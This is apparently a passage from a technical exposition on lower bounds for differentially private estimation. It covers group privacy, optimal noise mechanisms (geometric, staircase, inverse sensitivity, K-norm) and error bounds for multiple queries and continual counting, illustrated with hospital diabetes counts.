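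*Convergence Rates for Differentially Private Statistical Estimation* (Chaudhuri and Hsu, 2012) gives a related result that also covers approximate privacy with a small enough delta. If two datasets are at most ln(2)/ε records apart, the mean errors on the two datasets add up to at least a quarter of the gap between their true answers. Under pure privacy, the two output distributions overlap by at least 2/3 at that distance, so the sum is at least two thirds of the gap.

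### An observer with two hypotheses

The overlap also limits the statistical test behind differential privacy, in which an observer sees only the published count and has to decide whether it came from x or from x′. Let S be the set of answers that lead the observer to choose x, a the false alarm rate (choosing x′ when the dataset was x) and b the missed detection rate. Group privacy then gives

1 − a = Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(mε) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] = e^(mε) · b.

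So a + e^(mε)·b ≥ 1, and exchanging the datasets gives e^(mε)·a + b ≥ 1. *The Optimal Mechanism in Differential Privacy* (Geng and Viswanath, 2012) gives this derivation for neighbouring datasets, where m = 1. Adding the inequalities shows that a + b is at least 2/(1 + e^(mε)), so the two error rates cannot both be small. This bound is the same as the one for the overlap, because the overlap is the smallest sum of error rates that any observer can achieve.

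An accurate count would let the observer tell the two datasets apart more reliably than differential privacy allows. Suppose the observer picks whichever of 130 and 151 is closer to the published number. Any answer within 10.5 of the truth leads to the right choice, so if a mechanism is that accurate 90% of the time, the observer is wrong at most 10% of the time on either dataset. But at m = 21 and ε = 0.1, if the two error rates are equal, each must be at least 1/(1 + e^2.1) ≈ 10.9%. With the Laplace mechanism, this observer is wrong 17.5% of the time on either dataset.

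A useful private count must make it nearly impossible to distinguish datasets that differ in one record, but easy to distinguish datasets that differ in many. Epsilon determines how quickly the task gets easier as the number of differing records grows. At ε = 0.1, an observer with equal false-positive and false-negative rates must be wrong at least 47.5% of the time when the datasets differ in one record, 27% when they differ in ten and 4.7% when they differ in thirty. Hiding each person therefore also prevents readers of the count from reliably detecting differences of about ten people.

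Statisticians call this comparison of two hypotheses Le Cam's method, and use it to prove limits on what can be learned about a population from a random sample. *Differentially Private Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam* (2020) extends it to private mechanisms. The data now come from one of two populations, and m is replaced by the expected number of records that differ between matched samples from the two. The resulting bound has one term for ordinary sampling error and another for privacy. The privacy term grows as the expected number of differing records shrinks.

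### What the proof assumes

The lower bound of about 1/ε people depends on three premises.

1. The true answer moves with every changed record. Changing m suitable records must change the count by m, which requires that anyone's record could have either value. Some other statistics, such as a median, may barely move when a few records change, and their error can then be much smaller.
2. The dataset has more than about 1/ε records. When n is fixed and records are replaced, two datasets can differ in at most n records, so m cannot exceed n. A ward with 10 patients could always publish "5" and never be wrong by more than 5, whatever epsilon is. The 90% bound of 10.5 people at ε = 0.1 needs at least 21 patients. Under addition and removal the size of the dataset can vary, so this condition applies only if there is a public limit on it.
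3. The mechanism must be accurate on every dataset, or at least on both datasets in the proof. A hospital that always published "130" would be exactly right whenever the true count was 130, and it would reveal nothing.

Chaudhuri and Hsu make the third point about populations. A mechanism that only has to do well on one known distribution can ignore the data and publish that distribution's value. The theorem can therefore only show that the error is large on at least one of x and x′, without identifying which.

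A mechanism can still be more accurate at likely counts if it is less accurate at others. Suppose its mean error is η when the true count is 130. Consider a dataset that differs in m records and has a true count m away from 130. By group privacy, the mechanism's answers on that dataset are on average at most e^(mε)·η from 130, so their mean error is at least m − e^(mε)·η. At ε = 0.1, a mechanism with a mean error of one person at 130 must have a mean error of at least 13 people at 153, where m = 23. If its mean error at 130 is 0.1 people, its mean error at 176 is at least 36. The Laplace mechanism has a mean error of 10 at every count. Asi and Duchi prove a general version of this trade-off for other statistics, and borrow the statistical term "super-efficiency" for it.

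### Why cleverer methods obey the same bound

The proof uses only M's output distributions on the two datasets, so it holds even if M doesn't add noise to the true count, adds asymmetric noise, or takes unreasonably long to run. The bound also applies to any corrected answer an analyst derives from the output, because the post-processing rule ensures that the mechanism and the correction together are still ε-differentially private. Combining the count with last year's figures can reduce the error if this year's count is similar, but it increases the error on other datasets, as in the example of 130 and 153.

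A hospital might publish a differentially private table, artificial dataset or trained model instead of a count. Estimating the diabetes count from any of these is also post-processing, so the estimate must be wrong by about 1/ε people on some dataset, however detailed the release is.

Choosing the amount of noise after looking at the data does not avoid the lower bound either. The local sensitivity is the most that changing one record could alter the answer on the dataset at hand. Asi and Duchi point out that adding noise in proportion to it can violate privacy, because the local sensitivity itself may reveal something about the data. Some private mechanisms adapt to the dataset more carefully, and for a median they can be far more accurate than the Laplace mechanism. But group privacy still forces their output distributions on x and x′ to overlap.

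Adapting the noise to the dataset also helps little with counts. Changing one record can alter a count by 1 on every dataset, so the local sensitivity is always the same. Geng and Viswanath show that, under mild technical conditions, noise that does not depend on the true answer achieves the smallest worst-case error when that answer can be any integer or any real number.

### What doubling the dataset does

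Like the Laplace error, the lower bound measured in people does not depend on n once n is large enough. If the hospital grows from 1,000 to 2,000 patients, the 90% bound at ε = 0.1 stays at 10.5 people, which falls from 1.05% to about 0.53% of all patients. The Laplace error falls from 2.3% to 1.15%.

The fractional error shrinks faster than ordinary sampling error, which is proportional to 1/√n. Suppose the patients are a random sample from a region where 13% of people have diabetes. The number of diabetics in the sample then has a standard deviation of about 10.6 at n = 1,000 and 15 at n = 2,000, while the Laplace noise has a standard deviation of 14 in both cases. So privacy adds more error than sampling in the smaller hospital and less in the larger one, with the two equal at about 1,800 patients. Chaudhuri and Hsu find the same pattern for the mean of any bounded quantity. Their lower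 bound on the private error exceeds the sampling error only while n is below a constant times 1/ε², where the constant depends on how much the quantity varies.

A publisher could instead keep the relative error fixed and give members of larger groups stronger privacy. Fitzsimons (2026), in *Better Privacy Guarantees for Larger Groups*, works out how much stronger the privacy can be when the mean error may be up to a fixed fraction of each group's count, such as 10%. This answers a question that David Pujol and Damien Desfontaines posed in 2023. Fitzsimons measures privacy with zero-concentrated differential privacy, which is weaker than pure differential privacy because it limits certain averages of the privacy loss instead of its maximum.

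The mechanism adds Gaussian noise to the logarithm of the count plus a constant. One person changes the logarithm of a large count g by only about 1/g, so the same noise hides that person better in a larger group. The privacy loss under this definition falls as 1/g². For a fixed delta, this roughly corresponds to an epsilon proportional to 1/g, so doubling a group can roughly halve its members' epsilon at the same relative error. No mechanism can make the loss fall at a faster rate. For a permitted error of 10%, the proof compares a dataset containing a group of g people with one in which the group is about 2.1 times as large. An accurate mechanism must often distinguish the two counts, which would be impossible if the privacy loss were much below 1/g².

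## How small can the error on one number be, and when does the rule fail?

At ε = 0.1, the two-dataset proof shows that a private count has a worst-case mean error of at least 2.78 people, while the Laplace mechanism has a mean error of 10. The exact minimum is 9.98, so the Laplace mechanism is almost optimal. At ε = 10, however, its mean error is 0.1 people, about a thousand times the minimum.

### The geometric mechanism

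Counts are whole numbers, but Laplace noise is not. The geometric mechanism adds whole-number noise Z instead. With q = e^(−ε), its distribution is

Pr[Z = z] = (1 − q)/(1 + q) · q^|z|.

Each step away from zero multiplies the noise's probability by q. One person's record moves the true count by at most 1, so it changes the probability of any published number by a factor of at most 1/q = e^ε. The mechanism publishes the exact count 5% of the time at ε = 0.1 and 46% of the time at ε = 1.

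The series Σ z·q^z, summed from z = 1, equals q/(1 − q)². Counting both signs of the noise, the mean error is therefore

E|Z| = 2 · (1 − q)/(1 + q) · q/(1 − q)² = 2q/(1 − q²) = 2/(e^ε − e^(−ε)) = 1/sinh(ε).

The hyperbolic sine, sinh(ε), is close to ε when ε is small and close to e^ε/2 when ε is large.

No other whole-number noise has a smaller mean error, and the proof is short. Let p(z) be the probability of noise z. Privacy requires p(z + 1) ≥ q·p(z) and p(z − 1) ≥ q·p(z) for every z. Let R_k be the probability that the noise is at least k, and L_k the probability that it is at most −k.

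1. Adding up the privacy inequalities gives R_(k+1) ≥ q·R_k and L_(k+1) ≥ q·L_k.
2. The noise is either at least 0 or at most −1, so R_0 = 1 − L_1. Likewise L_0 = 1 − R_1.
3. Combining these, R_1 + L_1 ≥ q·(R_0 + L_0) = q·(2 − R_1 − L_1), so R_1 + L_1 ≥ 2q/(1 + q). This is the smallest possible probability of publishing a wrong count.
4. The mean error is the sum of R_k + L_k over all k ≥ 1. By step 1 it is at least (R_1 + L_1)·(1 + q + q² + …), which is at least 2q/((1 + q)(1 − q)) = 1/sinh(ε).

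The argument assumes that the noise has the same distribution at every count. Geng and Viswanath showed that, under mild conditions, this restriction does not raise the lowest achievable worst-case error.

### One mechanism for every user

People who read the same count may have different background knowledge and different uses for it. Ghosh, Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2008), in *Universally Utility-Maximizing Privacy Mechanisms*, proved that the geometric mechanism is optimal for all of them at once. Each user has a prior, which gives the probability p_i that the true count is i, and a loss function ℓ(i, r), which measures how bad it is to act on r when the true count is i. The loss can be any nonnegative function that never decreases as r moves away from i. After seeing the published number, the user updates the prior by Bayes' rule and picks the count with the smallest expected loss.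 No ε-differentially private mechanism, even one designed for that prior and loss function, would give the user a smaller expected loss.

Suppose an investigator knows that a hospital gave either all of its 99 patients a contaminated drug or none of them, with equal probability. At ε = 0.1, the published count is wrong 95% of the time. But if the investigator reads any number from 50 upwards as 99 and anything lower as 0, they are wrong only 0.35% of the time. A user with a different prior would interpret the same number differently. The curator doesn't need to know anyone's prior and can publish one count for all users, which uses the privacy budget once instead of once per user.

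The proof uses linear programming, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Let x_ir be the probability of publishing r when the true count is i, where i and r run from 0 to n. The user's expected loss, Σ p_i·x_ir·ℓ(i, r), is linear in these (n + 1)² unknowns. The constraints are also linear: the probabilities for each i are non-negative and add up to 1, and neighbouring counts satisfy x_ir ≥ q·x_(i+1)r and x_(i+1)r ≥ q·x_ir. They define a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, which is the same for every user. The expected loss reaches its minimum at a corner of this solid. The constraints that hold with equality at that corner, called tight constraints, determine its position.

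1. Take an optimal corner and compare the counts i and i + 1. Moving from i to i + 1 lowers the probability of small answers by the full factor q and raises that of large answers by the full factor 1/q. At most one answer in between can change by less. If two answers did, the curator could shift a little probability from the one farther from the truth to the nearer one, which would reduce the loss without violating privacy.
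2. A corner needs at least as many tight constraints as there are unknowns. Counting them shows that there are exactly as many slack (non-tight) places as answers that the mechanism never publishes.
3. Now take the geometric mechanism, and read every negative output as 0 and every output above n as n. All its privacy constraints are tight. A user who merges two adjacent outputs into one answer creates one slack place and leaves one answer unused. Merging runs of outputs can therefore reproduce any pattern that steps 1 and 2 allow. Since the tight constraints determine the corner, the merged mechanism is the optimal one.

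*Universally optimal privacy mechanisms for minimax agents* (Gupte, 2010) proves a similar result for users who have no prior and minimise their worst-case expected loss. No such result holds for the Laplace mechanism. If a user knows that the count is 0 or 1, with equal probability, their best guess is wrong with probability q/(1 + q) under the geometric mechanism and √q/2 under the Laplace mechanism. At ε = 10, these probabilities are 0.0045% and 0.34%.

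The theorem compares mechanisms whose output distribution depends only on the count. This restriction is harmless if users care only about how many patients have a condition and have no beliefs about which ones. It matters when users do have such beliefs, and Ghosh and colleagues construct two users of a three-record dataset for whom no single mechanism is optimal for both.

### Why this works only for a single count

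*Impossibility of Differentially Private Universally Optimal Mechanisms* (Brenner and Nissim, 2010) shows that the result does not extend to sums of values other than 0 and 1, to histograms with three or more bins, or to two or more counts published together. Its basic example has one record with the value 0, 1 or 2, and two users who each want the exact value. Ann considers all three values equally likely, while Bob knows the value is 0 or 1.

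At ε = ln 2, the only optimal mechanism for Ann publishes the true value half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Bob's best mechanism never publishes 2 and is wrong a third of the time. If Bob has to use Ann's mechanism, he sees a 2 a quarter of the time and has to guess, because a 2 is equally likely whether the truth is 0 or 1. Overall, he is wrong 3/8 of the time. A more informative mechanism cannot serve both users. So many of the privacy constraints on Ann's mechanism are tight that any private mechanism from which she could derive it is no more informative.

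Brenner and Nissim characterise the exceptions with a graph that joins two possible answers whenever neighbouring datasets can produce them. For a count, the graph is a line from 0 to n. For the single record above, it is a triangle, since replacing the record can turn any value into any other. No universally optimal mechanism exists if the graph contains a cycle, or if it branches without a cycle and epsilon is small enough. A single count is therefore essentially the only query that has a universally optimal mechanism.

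### Real-valued answers and large epsilon

For an answer that can be any real number, such as a total of hospital bills, Geng and Viswanath found that the best noise has a staircase-shaped density. For sensitivity Δ and a parameter γ between 0 and 1, it is

- f(x) = a for 0 ≤ x < γΔ,
- f(x) = a·e^(−ε) for γΔ ≤ x < Δ,
- f(x + kΔ) = e^(−kε)·f(x) for 0 ≤ x < Δ and k = 1, 2, 3, …,
- f(−x) = f(x),

where a = (1 − e^(−ε)) / (2Δ·(γ + e^(−ε)·(1 − γ))) makes the total probability 1. The density has a central step of width 2γΔ and then steps of width Δ on either side, each lower than the last by a factor of e^(−ε). Shifting the noise by at most Δ crosses at most one drop, so the mechanism is ε-differentially private.

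The optimality theorem assumes that the curator knows nothing about the function beyond its sensitivity. The cost of an error must be symmetric, must not fall as the error grows, and must not grow too fast, so that L(x + 1)/L(x) stays bounded for large x. The absolute and squared errors both qualify. The best γ depends on the cost. For the mean absolute error it is 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)), and the resulting error is

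Δ · e^(ε/2)/(e^ε − 1) = Δ/(2·sinh(ε/2)).

The table compares the three mechanisms' mean errors at sensitivity 1.

| ε | Laplace | Geometric (whole numbers) | Staircase (real numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.98 | 9.996 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.00009 | 0.0067 |

For small epsilon, the geometric error is about 1/ε − ε/6 and the staircase error is about 1/ε − ε/24. The minimum error is therefore 1/ε to leading order, including the constant. For large epsilon, the geometric error falls exponentially as 2e^(−ε) and the staircase error as e^(−ε/2), while the Laplace error falls only as 1/ε.

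At ε = 10, a mechanism's output can reveal almost every time which of two neighbouring datasets produced it, so the mechanism can almost always publish the true count. The geometric mechanism publishes the exact count 99.99% of the time. The staircase mechanism has a larger error because it must also hide changes smaller than 1, which never occur in a count. Some deployments use values of ε this large, and the 1/ε rule greatly overstates the error that privacy requires in them.

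Rounding the Laplace mechanism's output to the nearest whole number recovers part of the difference. The rounded count is off by at least k when the noise exceeds k − 1/2 in absolute value, which has probability e^(−ε(k − 1/2)). Adding these probabilities over k ≥ 1 gives a mean error of 1/(2·sinh(ε/2)), which equals the staircase value.

### Answers that barely move

The 1/ε rule also fails when changing many records cannot change the answer much. Suppose the question is "Does anyone in this hospital have diabetes?", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. One record can change the answer from 0 to 1, so the sensitivity is 1, as for a count, and the Laplace mechanism's mean error at ε = 0.1 is 10. But if the hospital always published 1/2, its error would never exceed 1/2. The smallest possible worst-case mean error is 1/(1 + e^ε), or 0.475 at ε = 0.1. The two-dataset proof with m = 1 shows that no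 mechanism can do better, and the hospital can achieve this error by publishing the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise.

On most datasets, replacing one record moves the median only a little, though it can move it a long way. Suppose a hospital has 1,001 patients whose exact ages are evenly spaced from 0 to 100 years, so the median is 50. Replacing one patient moves the median by at most 0.1 years, the gap to the next age. This is the median's local sensitivity on this dataset. The Laplace mechanism uses the largest local sensitivity on any dataset, which here is 100 years. If 501 patients were newborns and 500 were aged 100, replacing one newborn with a 100-year-old would move the median from 0 to 100. At ε = 0.1, the mechanism therefore adds noise with a mean size of 1,000 years.

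Noise in proportion to the local sensitivity would be much smaller, but it violates privacy. *Individual Differential Privacy* (2016) illustrates the problem with two datasets that both have a median of 0 but have local sensitivities of 0 and 1. One such pair, with values between 0 and 1, is the neighbouring datasets (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). No single change to the first dataset moves its median, so the mechanism adds no noise and always publishes 0. One change to the second can move its median to 1, so the mechanism adds noise and almost never publishes exactly 0. A nonzero output therefore proves that the dataset was not the first one.

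Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2011), in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*, the full version of a 2007 conference paper, solve this by also taking nearby datasets into account. The smooth sensitivity of a dataset x is

S(x) = max over all datasets y of LS(y) · e^(−β·d(x, y)),

where LS(y) is the local sensitivity of y, and d(x, y) is the number of records in which x and y differ. Changing one record of x changes each distance by at most 1, so it changes S by a factor of at most e^β. The amount of noise then reveals little about any one person. Laplace noise of scale 2S(x)/ε gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy if β = ε/(2·ln(2/δ)).

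This method can add a lot of noise because of a single nearby dataset with high local sensitivity. Asi and Duchi show this with a count rounded down to a multiple of some step. Suppose the hospital with 130 diabetics publishes only the number of full hundreds, which is 1. Changing one record cannot affect this number, but changing 30 can produce a dataset with exactly 100 diabetics, where one more change can lower the number to 0. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^(−6), the smooth sensitivity is therefore 0.9 and the noise has a scale of 18, equivalent to 1,800 diabetics.

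### The general rule

Asi and Duchi's lower bound for an individual dataset covers all of these cases. Let ω(x; k) be the furthest the true answer can move from its value on x when at most k records change. For a count, ω(x; k) is k as long as enough records can change. Consider the best mechanism for a curator who knows that the dataset is either x or one particular alternative, and choose the alternative that makes this hardest. According to Asi and Duchi, the larger of that mechanism's two mean errors is at least

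(1/8) · max over k of ω(x; k) · e^(−kε),

and at most the maximum over k of ω(x; k)/(1 + e^(kε/2)). For answers that don't move too abruptly, the maximum lies near k = 1/ε, so the error is about as large as the change in the answer when 1/ε records change.

For a count at ε = 10, 1/ε is less than one record, so the maximum is at k = 1 and the bound falls as e^(−ε). If the query is whether anyone has diabetes, the answer is 0 or 1, so ω never exceeds 1. When 130 patients have it, ω is 0 until k reaches 130, and the bound is negligible. With the evenly spaced ages, changing ten records moves the median by one year, so the error at ε = 0.1 should be about a year.

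The inverse sensitivity mechanism comes close to these bounds. Let len(x; t) be the smallest number of records that must change to make t the true answer. The mechanism publishes t with probability proportional to

e^(−len(x; t)·ε/2).

One person's record changes len by at most 1, so it changes this expression by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The sum that normalises the probabilities also changes by at most e^(ε/2), so the probability of each answer changes by a factor of at most e^ε. For the number of full hundreds, 31 diabetics' records must change to make the answer 0, and 70 other records must change to make it 2. At ε = 0.1, the mechanism publishes the correct answer 80% of the time and is almost never off by more than one.

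For a median, len(x; t) is the number of data points from the median up to t, so the mechanism is easy to run. It picks a gap between neighbouring ages and publishes a random point in it. The probability of picking the k-th gap from the median is proportional to the gap's length times e^(−kε/2). The table gives the mean errors for the 1,001 patients, with δ = 10^(−6) for the smooth-sensitivity mechanism.

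| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace mechanism | 100 years | 1,000 years |
| Laplace noise scaled to smooth sensitivity | 2.2 years | 214 years |
| Inverse sensitivity mechanism | 0.2 years | 2 years |
| Change in the median when 1/ε records change | 0.1 years | 1 year |

Reducing ε by a factor of ten multiplies the smooth-sensitivity error by about a hundred, but the inverse sensitivity error by only ten. This affects how small ε can be before privacy noticeably worsens an estimate of a population's median, which already has a sampling error proportional to 1/√n. Asi and Duchi show that the inverse sensitivity mechanism adds negligible error as long as ε is well above (log n)/√n. The smooth-sensitivity mechanism needs ε well above n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithms. For a million records, again ignoring logarithms, the thresholds are roughly 0.001 for inverse sensitivity and 0.03 for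 smooth sensitivity.

Asi and Duchi's guarantee is weaker for less regular statistics, where the inverse sensitivity mechanism may need an epsilon about log n times as large to reach the bound. For some functions, len is also hard to compute. *Unifying Laplace Mechanism with Instance Optimality in Differential Privacy* (Durfee, 2025) improves the mechanism for continuous answers. Durfee's version picks a gap in the same way but favours points within it that are closer to the true answer. This version has the same privacy guarantee, is always more accurate, and becomes a Laplace mechanism when every local sensitivity equals the global one.

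## How fast does the error grow when more questions are asked?

The noise needed to answer several questions depends on how much one record can change the whole list of answers. Fifty counts of patients by home state need hardly more noise than one count, because each patient lives in only one state. A hundred counts of separate yes/no attributes, such as diabetes, smoking and high blood pressure, need far more, because one patient's record can change all of them. Proving a lower bound that grows with the number of questions requires many datasets, rather than the two that sufficed for a single count.

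### The packing theorem

Let x₁, …, x_M be datasets that each differ from a common dataset x₀ in at most m records. For each x_i, choose a set G_i of acceptable outputs, so that no output is acceptable for two different datasets. If an ε-differentially private mechanism produces an acceptable output with probability at least 1/2 on every x_i, then

M ≤ 2 · e^(mε).

To prove the theorem, we run the mechanism on x₀. By group privacy, its output falls in each G_i with probability at least e^(−mε)/2. An output can fall in only one of these sets, so the M probabilities add up to at most 1. Hence M · e^(−mε)/2 ≤ 1, which is the theorem.

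Solving for m gives m ≥ ln(M/2)/ε. At ε = 1, for example, a private mechanism cannot reliably tell apart a million datasets that all lie within 13 records of a common one. The bound grows only with the logarithm of M, so the theorem is useful when there are exponentially many datasets to choose from. This is possible when a mechanism must release a list of answers, because each additional attribute doubles the number of possible records.

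*On the Geometry of Differential Privacy* (Hardt and Talwar, 2009) uses this argument for counts and other linear queries. *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (De, 2011) proves a version that applies to any query.

### A hundred attributes

Suppose each record lists d yes/no attributes and the hospital wants to publish how many patients have each one. In the starting dataset, nobody has any of them. For each of the 2^d possible combinations, we make a new dataset by giving that combination to the same m patients. Every count is then either m or 0, and any two of these new datasets differ by m in at least one count.

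Call an output acceptable if all d counts are less than m/2 from the truth. No output is acceptable for two of the datasets, so the packing theorem gives 2^d ≤ 2·e^(mε), or

m ≥ (d − 1) · ln 2 / ε.

If m is smaller than this, then on at least one of the datasets, the mechanism gets some count wrong by m/2 or more with probability above 1/2. The largest of the d errors is therefore at least about 0.35·d/ε people. At d = 100 and ε = 1, the right side is 68.6, so m = 68 gives an error of at least 34 people. Publishing all hundred proportions to within 1% therefore requires at least 3,400 patients, while publishing a single proportion requires about 100.

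The Laplace mechanism adds noise of scale d/ε to each count. In this example, each count has a mean error of 100 people, and the largest of the hundred errors averages about 520. In general, the largest error grows as d·ln(d)/ε, faster than the lower bound by a factor of ln d.

The curator can avoid this factor by choosing the noise for all the counts together. Let f₁(x), …, f_d(x) be the true counts, and publish the list a = (a₁, …, a_d) with a probability density proportional to

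exp(−ε · max over j of |a_j − f_j(x)|).

One record changes each true count by at most 1, so it changes the largest distance by at most 1 and the density by a factor of at most e^ε. The mechanism's largest error is distributed as the sum of d independent exponential random numbers with mean 1/ε. At d = 100 and ε = 1, the largest error averages 100 people, with a standard deviation of 10, and the mean error of a single count is about 50. Both errors are smaller than the Laplace mechanism's. The largest error is about three times the lower bound, so the worst error grows as d/ε.

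### Queries that tell all records apart

The proof used only one property of the attribute counts: any two different records give different answers to at least one question. The same argument covers every set of counting queries with this property. For each value v in the data universe X, make a dataset by giving the record v to the same m patients. For any two values, some query separates them, and its count differs by m between the two datasets. The packing theorem then gives |X| ≤ 2·e^(mε), so the worst error is at least about

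ln(|X|) / (2ε).

With d attributes, |X| is 2^d and the formula gives the d/ε bound. The bound is much smaller for a histogram, even though its counts also distinguish every value. For counts by 50 home states at ε = 0.1, the largest error must be at least 16 people on some dataset. Laplace noise of scale 2/ε, which is enough for privacy when neighboring datasets differ by replacing one person's record, has a largest error of 90 people on average. Both figures grow as the logarithm of the number of states. Increasing the number of bins from 50 to 2,500 therefore only about doubles the largest error, while the same increase in attributes would multiply it by fifty.

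Packing gives a weaker lower bound when δ is positive, because the δ term in the group privacy bound grows with m. The corrected packing bound in *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) cannot exceed order log(n/δ)/ε in this case, however large X is. Approximate privacy does allow smaller errors for attribute counts, growing roughly as √d.

### The shape of the possible changes

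Hardt and Talwar explained the difference between attributes and histogram bins geometrically. A list of d answers is a point in d-dimensional space, and changing one record moves that point. Let K be the convex body made up of all such moves and their weighted averages.

With three attribute counts, replacing one record can move each count up or down by 1, independently of the others, so K is a cube with sides of length 2 and a volume of 8. With three histogram bins, adding or removing one record changes only one count, by 1, so K is an octahedron. Its corners lie one unit from the centre along each axis, and its volume is 4/3. In d dimensions, the volumes are 2^d and 2^d/d!, so the second body becomes far smaller than the first as d grows.

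For any set of d linear queries, Hardt and Talwar prove that the expected straight-line distance between the published and the true list is at least a constant times

(d·√d / ε) · Vol(K)^(1/d).

This also follows from a packing argument. If fractional records are allowed, changing λ records can move the answers to any point in λK, which is K enlarged λ times. We fill λK with non-overlapping balls of radius r, each centred on the true answers for some dataset and containing that dataset's acceptable outputs. At λ = d/ε, the packing theorem allows at most 2·e^d balls. The volume of λK is then (d/ε)^d · Vol(K), and the volume of each ball is about (4.1·r/√d)^d. If r were much smaller than the formula above gives, more than 2·e^d balls would fit.

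Dividing this distance by √d gives a typical error per answer. For the cube, Vol(K)^(1/d) is 2, so the error per count is of order d/ε. For d histogram bins, Vol(K)^(1/d) is about 5.4/d, so the error per bin is of order 1/ε, regardless of the number of bins.

The K-norm mechanism adds noise shaped like the body K. The norm ‖v‖_K is the smallest factor by which K must be scaled to contain v. The mechanism publishes the list a with density proportional to exp(−ε·‖a − f(x)‖_K), where f(x) is the true list. One record moves f(x) by a vector in K, which changes this norm by at most 1, so the mechanism is ε-differentially private. When K is a cube, this is the mechanism described above for attribute counts, and for a histogram it adds independent Laplace noise to each bin. To draw the noise, the curator picks a uniformly random point in K and multiplies it by a random factor with mean (d + 1)/ε.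 The expected error is therefore (d + 1)/ε times the average distance from the centre of K to a point inside it.

The upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor for random queries, in which each possible record value counts as +1 or −1 at random. For d up to |X|/2, the error per answer is of order

min{ d, √(d · log(|X|/d)) } / ε,

while separate Laplace noise on each answer costs d/ε. With 100 such queries and 1,000 possible record values, this is about 15/ε instead of 100/ε, ignoring constants. The advantage disappears as |X| approaches 2^d.

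The K-norm mechanism can perform badly when K is long in some directions and thin in others, because a random point in such a body may lie far from the centre even though the volume is small. In such cases, Hardt and Talwar split K into parts and apply the mechanism to each part in turn. Assuming the slicing conjecture, they proved that the resulting error is within a factor of order (log d)^(3/2) of the smallest possible for any set of linear queries. According to this conjecture from convex geometry, every convex body of volume 1 has a flat slice whose volume exceeds a constant that doesn't depend on the dimension. Boaz Klartag and Joseph Lehec proved it in 2024, so Hardt and Talwar's theorem no longer depends on an unproved assumption.

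### Queries that are not counts

De simplified the volume argument and removed its need for datasets with fractional numbers of people. De also showed that some questions are harder to answer privately than any counts, even though one record can change each answer by at most 1.

The construction starts from exponentially many datasets, called centres. Each centre gets a "bump", a function that is highest at that centre and falls by 1 for every record that changes, until it reaches zero. The centres are far enough apart that no two bumps overlap. Each question has a random plus or minus sign for each bump, and its answer on a dataset is the signed height of the bump there, or zero if there is none. For any two centres, a random question has a 50% chance of giving answers with opposite signs. With enough questions, every pair of centres therefore has at least one question that separates it,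 so the packing theorem applies.

For k of De's questions, the error is of order min{k, |X|}/ε, where |X| is the number of possible record values. Counts need less error when k is at least |X|, because a curator can publish a noisy histogram over X and let analysts add up the bins, which gives a typical error of order √|X|/ε on any count. With 10,000 questions and 10,000 possible record values, the error is about 100/ε for counts and 10,000/ε for De's questions, ignoring constants and logarithms. De calls these questions contrived, but they show that sensitivity alone does not determine how much error a list of questions needs.

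### Running counts and the binary tree

Suppose a hospital reports every day how many cases of a disease it has seen so far. In the standard model, the data is a stream of n bits, where n is now the number of time steps, and the hospital publishes all n running counts. A bit is 1 if a case occurred at that step. Each case belongs to a different person, and neighbouring streams differ in one bit.

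An extra case on the first day raises every running count by 1, so adding Laplace noise to each count separately requires a scale of n/ε. The hospital could instead add noise of scale 1/ε to each day's bit and sum the noisy bits. But a running count near the end of the stream contains almost n noise terms, so its error grows as √n.

The binary tree mechanism reduces the number of noisy terms in each running count. Cynthia Dwork, Moni Naor, Toniann Pitassi and Guy Rothblum introduced it in 2010, and Hubert Chan, Elaine Shi and Dawn Song did so independently the same year. For a stream of eight days, the hospital makes 15 noisy counts: one for each day, one for each of the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, one for each half, and one for the whole period. Suppose the daily bits are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. The true count is 3 for days 1–4, 1 for days 5–6 and 1 for day 7. The hospital adds the noisy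 versions of these three counts to get the running count for day 7, whose true value is 5. Each day belongs to four of the intervals, so Laplace noise of scale 4/ε on each count protects all 15 together. The hospital can publish each running count on the day itself, because the intervals it needs are complete by then.

In a stream of n steps, each step belongs to at most h = 1 + log₂(n) intervals (rounded down). The noise has scale h/ε, and each running count sums at most h noisy numbers. The table gives the standard deviation of the error at the worst step for ε = 1.

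| Method | 1,024 steps | 1,048,576 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Separate noise on each running count | 1,448 | about 1.5 million |
| Noise on each step's bit | 45 | 1,448 |
| Binary tree | 49 | 133 |

At about a thousand steps, the tree is no better than adding noise to each bit, but at a million steps its error is about eleven times smaller. *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Harrison and Leeman, 2026) gives a short proof that the largest error over the whole stream is of order log²(n)/ε.

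The 2010 paper by Dwork and her co-authors also contains a lower bound of order log(n)/ε, which follows from the packing theorem. A stream of n zeros can be divided into blocks of k steps, and each block gives a new stream with ones in that block and zeros elsewhere. These n/k streams each differ from the zero stream in k bits. For any two of them, the running counts differ by k at the end of the earlier block. If the mechanism's largest error is below k/2 at least half the time on every one of them, then n/k ≤ 2·e^(kε), so k must be at least roughly log(n)/ε. For a stream of 1,048,576 steps at ε = 1, this gives an error of at least 5 people.

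The upper and lower bounds differed by a factor of log n until 2026. That year, Harrison and Leeman proved that any purely private mechanism has an error of order log²(n)/ε, as did Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen (2026) in *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting*. Both results hold even if the mechanism sees the whole stream in advance, so the rate comes from publishing so many related counts, and not knowing the future doesn't increase it.

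### Where the second logarithm comes from

The 2010 argument shows that an error of size k, where k is of order log(n)/ε, must occur somewhere in the stream. The new proofs show that errors of this size must occur at about log n different scales, from the whole stream down to short blocks, and that these errors add up. Harrison and Leeman's proof goes as follows.

1. Take a stream made of blocks of k steps, where k is a small multiple of log(n)/ε. Every block is all zeros or all ones, at random. Flip one randomly chosen block, J. This raises or lowers every later running count by k.
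2. Give an observer the published counts for the original stream and the true counts for the flipped one. Subtracting one from the other leaves the mechanism's own errors plus a step of height k at block J.
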